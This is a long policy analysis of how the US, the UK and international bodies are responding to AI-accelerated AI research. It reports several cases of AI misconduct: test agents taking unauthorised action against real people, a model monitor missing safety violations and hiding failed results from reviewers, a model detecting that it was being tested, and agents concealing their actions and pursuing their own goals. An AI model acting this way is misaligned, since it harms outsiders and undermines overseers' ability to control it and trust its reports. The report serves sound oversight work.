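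On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), in *What's In A Name?*, notes that the order leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. In federal documents, the term now also covers ordinary software, so readers can't tell from the name of a task force or agency whether it works on recursive self-improvement.

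### A task force and five deadlines

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its vice chairs are Scott Kupor, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its leaders can pressure companies but need another agency's powers to compel them.

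The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Four months is fast for a government study, though slow for an emergency. If AI progress doubled in speed, those four months would bring as much progress as eight months at the old pace.

At the same meeting, the task force agreed to commission a risk report from the president's science advisers. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". AI research automation would fit best under model control, but the task force has not said that the report will include it.

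Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

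Such a system, like the incident rules in Europe and California, would probably miss acceleration, because agents that speed up research may be doing what their developer asked.

In November the Justice Department launched a separate body with a similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force. Bonk (2026) reports in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* that the task force's job is to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology, so it is mainly concerned with misuse.

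The accord itself had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some after the task force met the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
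| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

These commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies have four weeks to hire an auditor, whereas METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to answer one main question, even with unusually good access. The standards are also internal, so an auditor may end up checking a company against standards the company wrote.

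Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from strict rules about who may perform them, but the question is a good one. An accountant who signs off a company's books needs a licence and follows common standards. Auditors of frontier AI have no equivalent requirements, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, finds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

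The deadlines will probably affect Anthropic and OpenAI least, since both already have safety teams and outside evaluators. They could matter more at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no data on AI research abilities, and at Meta, whose framework does not name AI research automation as a risk. A new auditor could ask from the start for each company's rate of progress. The accord gives the auditor no right to an answer, but a company would find it awkward to refuse when a rival had already let METR publish an estimate. Microsoft and Amazon name AI research automation in their frameworks, but neither signed the accord, so the deadlines do not apply to them.

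### What the government could already compel

Several older powers could reach a company that refused to help. None of them was made for accelerated AI development.

| Power | Does it need the company's cooperation? | Use in a fast-moving case | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements and early access | Yes | Test a model before release | A company can decline, and internal use may fall outside the agreement |
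| Consumer protection subpoenas | No, though a company can fight them in court | Obtain documents and testimony | The inquiry has to concern unfair or deceptive practices |
| Procurement | Not to stop buying; yes for new contract terms | Exclude a supplier, or make disclosure a condition of a contract | A company can give up government business and continue its research |
| Export controls | No | Keep chips or technology from going abroad | They do not stop research inside the United States |
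| Defense Production Act | No | Require information from an industry important to national defence | Its use to halt research would be legally doubtful |
| Emergency economic powers | No | Block dealings with foreign parties | The emergency must come largely from abroad |
| Securities law | No | Require a listed company to tell investors about important risks | It covers only what matters to investors |

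The FTC is already using its subpoena power. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in mid-October the commission confirmed the subpoenas, which were part of an inquiry that began in the summer. The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how the company designs its models.

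The FTC can probably find out about acceleration more easily than it can punish it. It could reasonably ask for the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and compare its estimate of the speed-up with the more reassuring public wording, to see whether the company had misled the public about safety. But it would then have to show that customers were likely to be misled about something important to them, and that would probably be hard to show from a cautiously worded research estimate. The FTC would have a much stronger case if a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had. The accord's voluntary promises could therefore acquire some legal force once companies advertise them.

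Procurement is the bluntest of these powers. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that a court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The government can therefore harm a developer without its consent, but it did so here because the company wanted more limits on its model. This gives other companies little reason to expect that the government would use the same power to make research safer.

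Export controls could preserve an American lead by keeping advanced chips from foreign developers. They do little about research in the United States, and some chips get past them. PBS News (2026), in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, reports that Huang now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips.

The federal government has come closest to requiring AI developers to report on their work through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order under the act that required developers to tell the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold California later adopted, and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could quickly issue a similar order that also required developers to report the rate of progress, although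 most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them. An order to stop a training run would be much more open to legal challenge, because the act is mainly meant to get companies to produce things the country needs.

The public has so far learned more about acceleration through securities law than through any of the government's other powers, because Anthropic disclosed in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold. That disclosure depended on the timing of Anthropic's IPO. Basu reports that OpenAI has postponed its own IPO, so the public will not get the same disclosures from it.

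### The argument over robust regulation

The administration sees AI as a contest that America has to win. Its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), presents heavy regulation as an obstacle to innovation and to America's lead. Trump has since accepted that AI carries risks. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

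There is also a practical case for self-regulation, because companies know their models better than any agency does and can change an internal control in a day, while a federal rule often takes years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that self-regulation can be effective, but only if the government and others take part. The accord did get six competing companies to agree on the same four layers of control, which Congress had not done.

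Critics reply that the companies' conduct already shows why outsiders need to check them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting the results of high-stakes AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep their promises, so observers can't tell whether self-policing is working.

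Some of the pressure for more government involvement comes from the industry. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and warns of new risks "as AI increasingly accelerates AI development". To address those risks, the proposal would also need to cover companies' internal use of their models. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so they may have commercial reasons to favour such rules.

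Competition with China is a serious argument against making American companies stop AI development alone, but a weak one against making them report how fast their development is going. An assessment like METR's takes few of a frontier developer's resources, and a confidential report to the government would reveal nothing to Chinese developers unless it leaked. The administration also needs this information, since it cannot judge how much of its lead America can give up for safety without knowing how fast that lead is growing.

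### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

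The easiest bill to pass may be one that already had support in the old, Republican-led House. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, to write the testing centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or reorganise, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law, and the centre could still depend on companies' consent. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

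The most useful addition to prepare for accelerated AI development would be a requirement that large developers regularly send index scores to the centre for all their strongest models. New York's new office could impose a similar requirement by regulation.

Congressional committees can act sooner because they don't need the president's signature to subpoena METR's unredacted assessment, Anthropic's forecasts for future models and OpenAI's internal estimates. They can hear the evidence in private if publishing it would help rivals. A company could still delay a subpoena for months by fighting it in court. Anthropic might not resist, since its chief executive has asked Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing.

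## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart and tests some of the most advanced models before release, but it has no legal right to see them. It knows much more about what new models can do than about how fast companies are building the next ones. When its directors warned the prime minister in November 2026 that AI might advance faster than people could control it, their figures on the pace of research came from the companies and METR.

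### Money and access without legal powers

Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in 2023, and it has tested frontier models since November of that year. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers and is not an independent regulator.

The Associated Press's comparison with the American centre implies that the British institute has a budget of roughly $80 million. At customer prices, that would buy a year's computing for about 45 of OpenAI's heaviest users of agents. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the latest Budget added £500 million, but this must also pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It is unclear how much of this money the institute will get, or how many people it now employs.

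A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of only a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This access depends on the developers' consent, so they can refuse it, delay it or limit it to certain tests.

The institute tests models on the open internet with some safety filters switched off, to find out what they could do if misused. This testing carries risks. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber challenge, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A government body that tests the most capable models needs containment as good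 as the developers', and has to keep improving it as the models improve.

Access before release also comes too late to cover much of the research a model makes possible. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, immediately uses it for research, and gives the institute access three weeks before an April launch. Even if the testers find a serious problem, the model will already have been used for about three months to help build its successor. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the directors' letter, reports that companies now use their best models internally for months before any state tester gets access.

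| Evidence | Can the institute see it? | What it could show about acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Public models | Yes | How fast released models are improving, after a delay |
| Models about to be released | If the developer agrees | The same, a little earlier |
| Models used only inside a company | If the developer agrees, and often months late | How far the company is ahead of its public products |
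| Training data and methods | No right to see them | Whether the gains come from better data, new methods or more computing power |
| Research logs and internal forecasts | No right to see them | How much of the research AI does, and whether progress would slow without it |

The European Commission's AI Office, by contrast, can legally demand much of this evidence for models within the AI Act's scope, but it may lack the staff to interpret it.

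### Faster progress in the institute's own tests

The institute's strongest evidence of acceleration comes from cybersecurity. Like METR, it rates the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on more than 30 models, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* notes that this figure was for cyber tasks, and that METR had found a similar result for software development.

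By February 2026 the institute had revised its estimate to a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, a figure quoted in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. At the old rate, a system that can handle a one-hour task would handle a task of about 2.8 hours a year later. At the new rate, it would handle one of nearly six hours. The two estimates may cover different periods, so some of the difference could come from the choice of models. But the institute made the newer estimate before it reported on Mythos and GPT-5.5.

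These results do not show why models are improving faster. AI agents may have sped up the research, or developers may have trained models more on cyber tasks, and tests of finished models can't easily distinguish between the two. Hacking skill is also only one part of what METR's broader index is meant to measure.

The institute also tests the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, and success rates rose from 5% to 60% over the two years the trends report covers. This trend bears more directly on loss of control, because a research agent that could copy itself outside a test would be much harder to shut down.

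The institute has also measured how quickly openly available models catch up with closed ones. On its cyber tests, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the more recent gap holds in other fields, an open model could catch up before a developer had finished six months of work on safeguards.

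### What lay behind Burnham's warning

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read a committee of senior MPs a passage from a letter the institute had sent him. The passage, from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), said there was evidence of AI accelerating development, but that how far this would go was "highly uncertain". The transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows that Burnham then added that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), misattributes this remark to the letter.

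The letter gathers figures from several organisations and does not seem to include a new measurement of the rate of progress. According to ai-monitor, its newest figures are about OpenAI, where each researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from 3.1 in mid-August and half a day at the start of the year. The agents need no human help with almost half of the research tasks that take several hours. The letter also cites Anthropic's 26% figure for AI-led research and METR's estimate that the pace has doubled.

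Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that OpenAI valued its research agents' September use at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.

Only METR's estimate measures the rate of progress, while the other figures measure how much companies use AI. Burnham's claim was therefore well supported if he meant that AI is doing far more of the research. The evidence that models are improving faster as a result is much weaker and still comes mainly from Anthropic.

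The institute's contribution to the letter is mostly about oversight. It asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to check another model's work for known safety violations. Astra missed 19% of the violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because that reasoning contained plausible excuses that Astra accepted. Faisal also reports that Astra hid failed results from reviewers.

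These results matter because companies already rely on AI to monitor AI. ai-monitor, citing the letter, reports that about 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and that people read only about 50 of roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged by an automated monitor. Anthropic's monitor may well be better than Astra in the institute's test. But if a monitor misses a fifth of violations, hiring more people to read the flagged transcripts would not catch the violations it missed.

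The institute's own methods also work less well when a model suspects it is being tested, because good behaviour is then weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Astra suspected this in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. The institute has fewer other sources of evidence than a developer, which can also study how the model behaves in actual use.

The letter also says that OpenAI has classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's framework requires little at High beyond the security the company already applied, so the classification is useful mainly as information for outsiders.

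De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that, unless something changes, AI might improve faster than people learn to oversee and control it, though they again said they were highly uncertain. That is a fair reading, because the evidence that oversight is weak is fairly strong, but the evidence on how much time there is to fix it is weaker.

### Advice for developers

The institute published its technical primer on the same day as the letter. The primer covers actions that developers could take and evidence that would help governments and the public keep track of AI research automation. The institute writes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. It adds that the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. A hidden flaw in one model could then affect its successors, so testing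 only the newest model might come too late to find where the problem began.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the AI Security Institute wrote that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge during development. It proposed to work with companies on better practices, which could later inform formal standards. Developers do not have to follow this advice, and the institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

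The institute could estimate acceleration itself if companies gave it the data. It already calculates how fast AI abilities double. Adding dated results for unreleased models would extend that work modestly. To judge what caused any acceleration, it would also need the companies' forecasts and their figures on computing power and research staff. Companies could supply all of this in confidence.

Burnham wants independent experts to check developers' work, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", and has offered companies the institute's help with evaluations. Such an offer will appeal most to companies that already give outsiders access.

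Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada also have AI safety institutes, but none appears to have published comparable work on AI research automation. Most leading developers are American, so these institutes depend on voluntary access at least as heavily as the British institute does. The UK government told the House of Lords in September that the British institute shares its latest information on frontier models with its counterparts (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), though this cannot include internal data that developers have not given it.

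### Why Britain still has no AI bill

According to the same answer, existing regulators in Britain deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", so a medical regulator would handle a diagnostic tool and a financial regulator would handle a system that approves loans. This makes sense for finished products, but no existing regulator is clearly responsible for a model that has no customers because a company uses it only to build its successor.

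On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, asks for protections that cover AI's whole supply chain and lifecycle, and for a single regulator able to enforce them. The committee was mainly concerned with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, so a bill based on its report might not address the rate of AI progress. But a law that covered the whole lifecycle could at least apply to models before they go on sale.

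The government replied on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before a dedicated British bill, which has no timetable. A separate cybersecurity bill now before Parliament will cover data centres and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. Burnham accepted that this bill does not fully deal with AI. Its reporting duty, like the incident rules elsewhere, would not capture accelerated AI development.

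Burnham's case for acting internationally first rests on Britain's position. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, he told the United Nations in September that Britain could be an "honest broker", with close ties to America and the European Union and working relations with China, India and Brazil. Most frontier developers are outside Britain. A strict national law might also make it harder to win over the American president, who had told the same assembly hours earlier that he would resist attempts to restrain AI.

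Other explanations for the delay are less flattering. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reports that Britain had also not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control. This was odd, because the government wanted international principles first.

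Burnham hopes to conclude his proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, at a G20 summit in November 2027. That is a long wait if AI progress has doubled in speed, and he has acknowledged that governments may have to start introducing safeguards before then.

Waiting for an international agreement is easier to defend for rules on how companies must build AI, which work better if many countries share them, than for a duty to disclose. California did not wait for one before requiring summaries of internal risk. Google DeepMind, a leading developer, has its headquarters in London, and a short bill could require it and other developers operating in Britain to report their rate of progress, including the results of unreleased models.

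Companies might share less with the institute if it had legal powers, since they may be open with it partly because it cannot punish them. Parliament could avoid this by giving the powers to the regulator that Sobel's committee wants and leaving the technical work to the institute. Parliament would also need to make the institute more accountable. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting it had requested in July, for an inquiry into AI and work, was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

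## International bodies and agreements

Burnham wants countries to agree on common principles for AI before Britain legislates, but existing international bodies can do little more than describe accelerated AI development. None has a right to see a developer's data, and governments have never agreed how fast AI would have to progress before they acted together. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries called for a stronger institution, but the United States and China did not join them.

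### Two scientific panels

World leaders commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. It gives governments a review of the research on advanced AI and makes no policy recommendations. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), found that experts disagree about whether automating AI research could dramatically accelerate progress in the coming decade.

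A pilot study asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make six years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in two years. AI specialists gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record, gave 8%, which apparently rose to 18% if AI systems could beat human researchers on month-long projects. The question describes a threefold acceleration that lasts two years, so METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at one company doesn't answer it, but the estimate is a good reason to ask the forecasters again.

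The report came out in February, and some of its evidence was soon out of date. It cited a benchmark on which AI agents beat people at two-hour research engineering tasks but did worse than people at eight-hour ones. By November, according to the letter to Burnham, OpenAI's agents were finishing many research tasks of several hours by themselves.

The report's list of unknowns has held up better. Bengio and colleagues found "minimal empirical understanding" of what happens when AI automates its own development. Nobody knew how much human oversight the process would need, or whether slow, large-scale experiments would hold it back. The report also includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treats all four as plausible. A government could cite them to support almost any policy, but the report's advice to plan for several outcomes is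 sound.

The team recognised early that a yearly report was too slow. In October 2025, nine months after the first edition, Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* announced a shorter "Key Update". A second update (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*) followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management. These updates give governments summaries sooner, but they can't include much about results that developers keep private.

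The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its mandate covers subjects from health to culture but excludes military uses. The main warning in the panel's July 2026 *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep up with the growth in AI's capabilities.

The panel also found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle is doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At the slow end of that range, complexity grows a little more than threefold in a year, and at the fast end it grows eightfold. The figure is of little use for detecting acceleration because the pace could rise by three-quarters and still be within the range.

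The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has been quicker when writing about a single event. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) introduced a brief on the Hugging Face attack about two months after it happened. The panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It also found that stopping this attack did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

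A similar brief on acceleration is probably the fastest official assessment any international body could now produce. The panel's findings do not need UN approval, so no government could delay it. But the panel cannot make companies hand over evidence, and Anthropic redacted the best evidence on acceleration.

Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. His dual role should help the two bodies avoid duplicating work. It also gives one scientist, who has long warned about loss of control, a large part in both.

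### Testing across borders

The national AI institutes work together through a network that began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members came from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

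The network's joint tests have covered how models behave in different languages and whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The main purpose was to learn how to run the same test in several countries and get comparable results. The network does not appear to have tested whether AI can automate AI research or tried to measure the rate of AI progress.

It would be well placed to agree on a method for measuring acceleration, since the leading companies each define a worrying acceleration differently. If the institutes settled on one index, one baseline and a rule for including unreleased models, governments could at least compare companies. The US government also still cooperates on measurement.

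That cooperation is fragile, though. Linford (2026) reports in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* that the American government asked its AI companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute, then dropped the request in October. British testers therefore depend on the consent of both the developers and the American government.

Agreements between pairs of countries add a little. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed in November, sets out the two governments' plans to share testing practices and knowledge of what advanced systems can do, but it creates no legal obligations.

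### Company reports, dialogues and summits

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run a reporting framework for it since February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes their answers without auditing them. The code lists models training other models as one of the risks developers should consider, but the questionnaire has no question about how fast a company's models are improving.

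The OECD also runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents and "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. In September 2026 it logged warnings from the UN and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that advanced AI was nearing recursive self-improvement. The entry, OECD's *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and does not represent the organisation's official view. The hazard category is still useful because it could include a doubling in the pace of research, which the incident rules in Europe and the American states would probably not cover.

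Governments discuss AI at the UN's Global Dialogue and at a separate series of summits. The Bletchley Park summit led to the safety report, and the Seoul summit led to the company commitments. The summits have since moved towards investment and development. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The table gives the main facts about each body, but it is unclear what most of them cost to run.

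| Body or process | Who takes part | Who runs it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec | Yearly, with shorter updates in 2025 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, serving in a personal capacity | The UN's digital technology office, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO | Yearly, with briefs on urgent subjects |
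| Network of institutes | Government testing bodies | Britain coordinates it | Occasional joint tests |
| G7 code and OECD reporting | Companies that volunteer | The OECD | Yearly reports |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN member states | The UN | Geneva in July 2026, New York in May 2027 |
| AI summits | Governments, companies and researchers | The host country | Roughly once a year |
| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | The country holding the presidency | A yearly leaders' summit |

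Most of these work to a yearly rhythm, so a sudden acceleration could go undiscussed for months.

### The September call

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a statement that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The statement had 22 signatories from 20 countries at its launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026).

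Thirteen of the countries are at least partly in Europe: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye and Kazakhstan. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Most signatories lead their countries, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates. Other leaders can still join.

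The signatories ask for three things:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
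3. UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third request matters most for accelerated AI development. An institution that called governments together when a developer crossed a threshold would provide the warning that is missing now. However, the signatories did not define a threshold, and they asked countries only to explore the idea. They expressed concern about the pace of development but did not ask anyone to measure it. They also did not specify whether "deployment" includes use inside a company.

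The call contains requests but no money, deadline or duty for the countries that signed it, which probably made it easy to sign. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed by text message within ten minutes.

Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney used to chair. That board coordinates financial rules among the G20 countries, but its standards are not binding until national regulators adopt them. A similar body for AI could start work without a treaty, though it would have the most trouble in countries without an AI regulator, including the United States.

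Two days after the call, the heads of leading AI companies asked the UN to regulate their technology, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the week's talk of pacing and coordination but thought the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham chose a different forum. In September he proposed to use Britain's G20 presidency to broker a global agreement (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, covers the announcement), and in November he set out four "guardrails" for it. The Prime Minister's Office describes them as follows:

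1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham presented recursive self-improvement as the reason for the compact, but none of the four guardrails mentions it. The second could cover acceleration if governments required companies to disclose their rate of progress, and the third could give evaluators like METR an official role. Whether they do will depend on the details. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. If those standards include a way to measure acceleration,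 governments will have a specific proposal to debate over the next year.

The G20's great advantage is that both the United States and China belong to it. But it works by consensus, so either could remove anything specific from the text, and its declarations have no legal force. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes a plan that faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and very little time. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which may be what remains if members can't reach consensus.

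### Inspections, alarms and urgent warnings

No international body can send inspectors into AI companies the way the International Atomic Energy Agency sends them to nuclear sites under agreements with the countries concerned. METR gained access to Anthropic because the company allowed it. Researchers have designed ways to verify limits on AI development, but no government has adopted them in a treaty.

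Governments also have not agreed on an alarm level. To set one, they would have to agree in advance on how to measure progress, which would be harder than choosing a number. METR's ratio for Anthropic depended heavily on the method. If governments had agreed to meet once the pace of AI progress doubled, a country that wanted to avoid the meeting could have picked a method that put the figure below two.

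Countries have no official channel for sending each other urgent warnings. Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors that it had met its threshold, and Britain's institute wrote to its own prime minister. Kenya's president signed the September call but would probably learn of a sudden acceleration from the news.

The nuclear precedent for reporting accidents is encouraging. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention that obliges countries to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed it. A comparable agreement on AI would need only a list of events to report and someone to receive the reports, without inspectors or limits on research. But governments adopted the nuclear convention only after a disaster, and a government can pass on a warning only if companies are required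 to inform it first.

Nobody checks whether companies or countries keep their promises. The companies that missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework faced no formal consequences.

### An agreement without Washington or Beijing

The Trump administration has rejected centralised international control of AI. The safety report lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated advisers. Støre, quoted by Zeff and colleagues, summed up the American position as "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition." Støre is hardly neutral, and there is a serious argument for the policy. If America obeyed an international limit and China evaded it, China would gain the lead, and nobody can yet verify that a rival is complying.

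China has been more supportive of international rules. It signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, supports a central role for the UN, and in 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. But it also has an interest in rules that slow the leading country, and it does not appear to have offered to open its laboratories to inspectors. Its support for cooperation is therefore more credible on standards and access to technology than on verified limits.

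The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) questions whether global rules for frontier AI can work with both countries missing. The available evidence supports that doubt. Two countries, evidently the same two, hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026). None of the countries that signed the September call is home to a leading developer.

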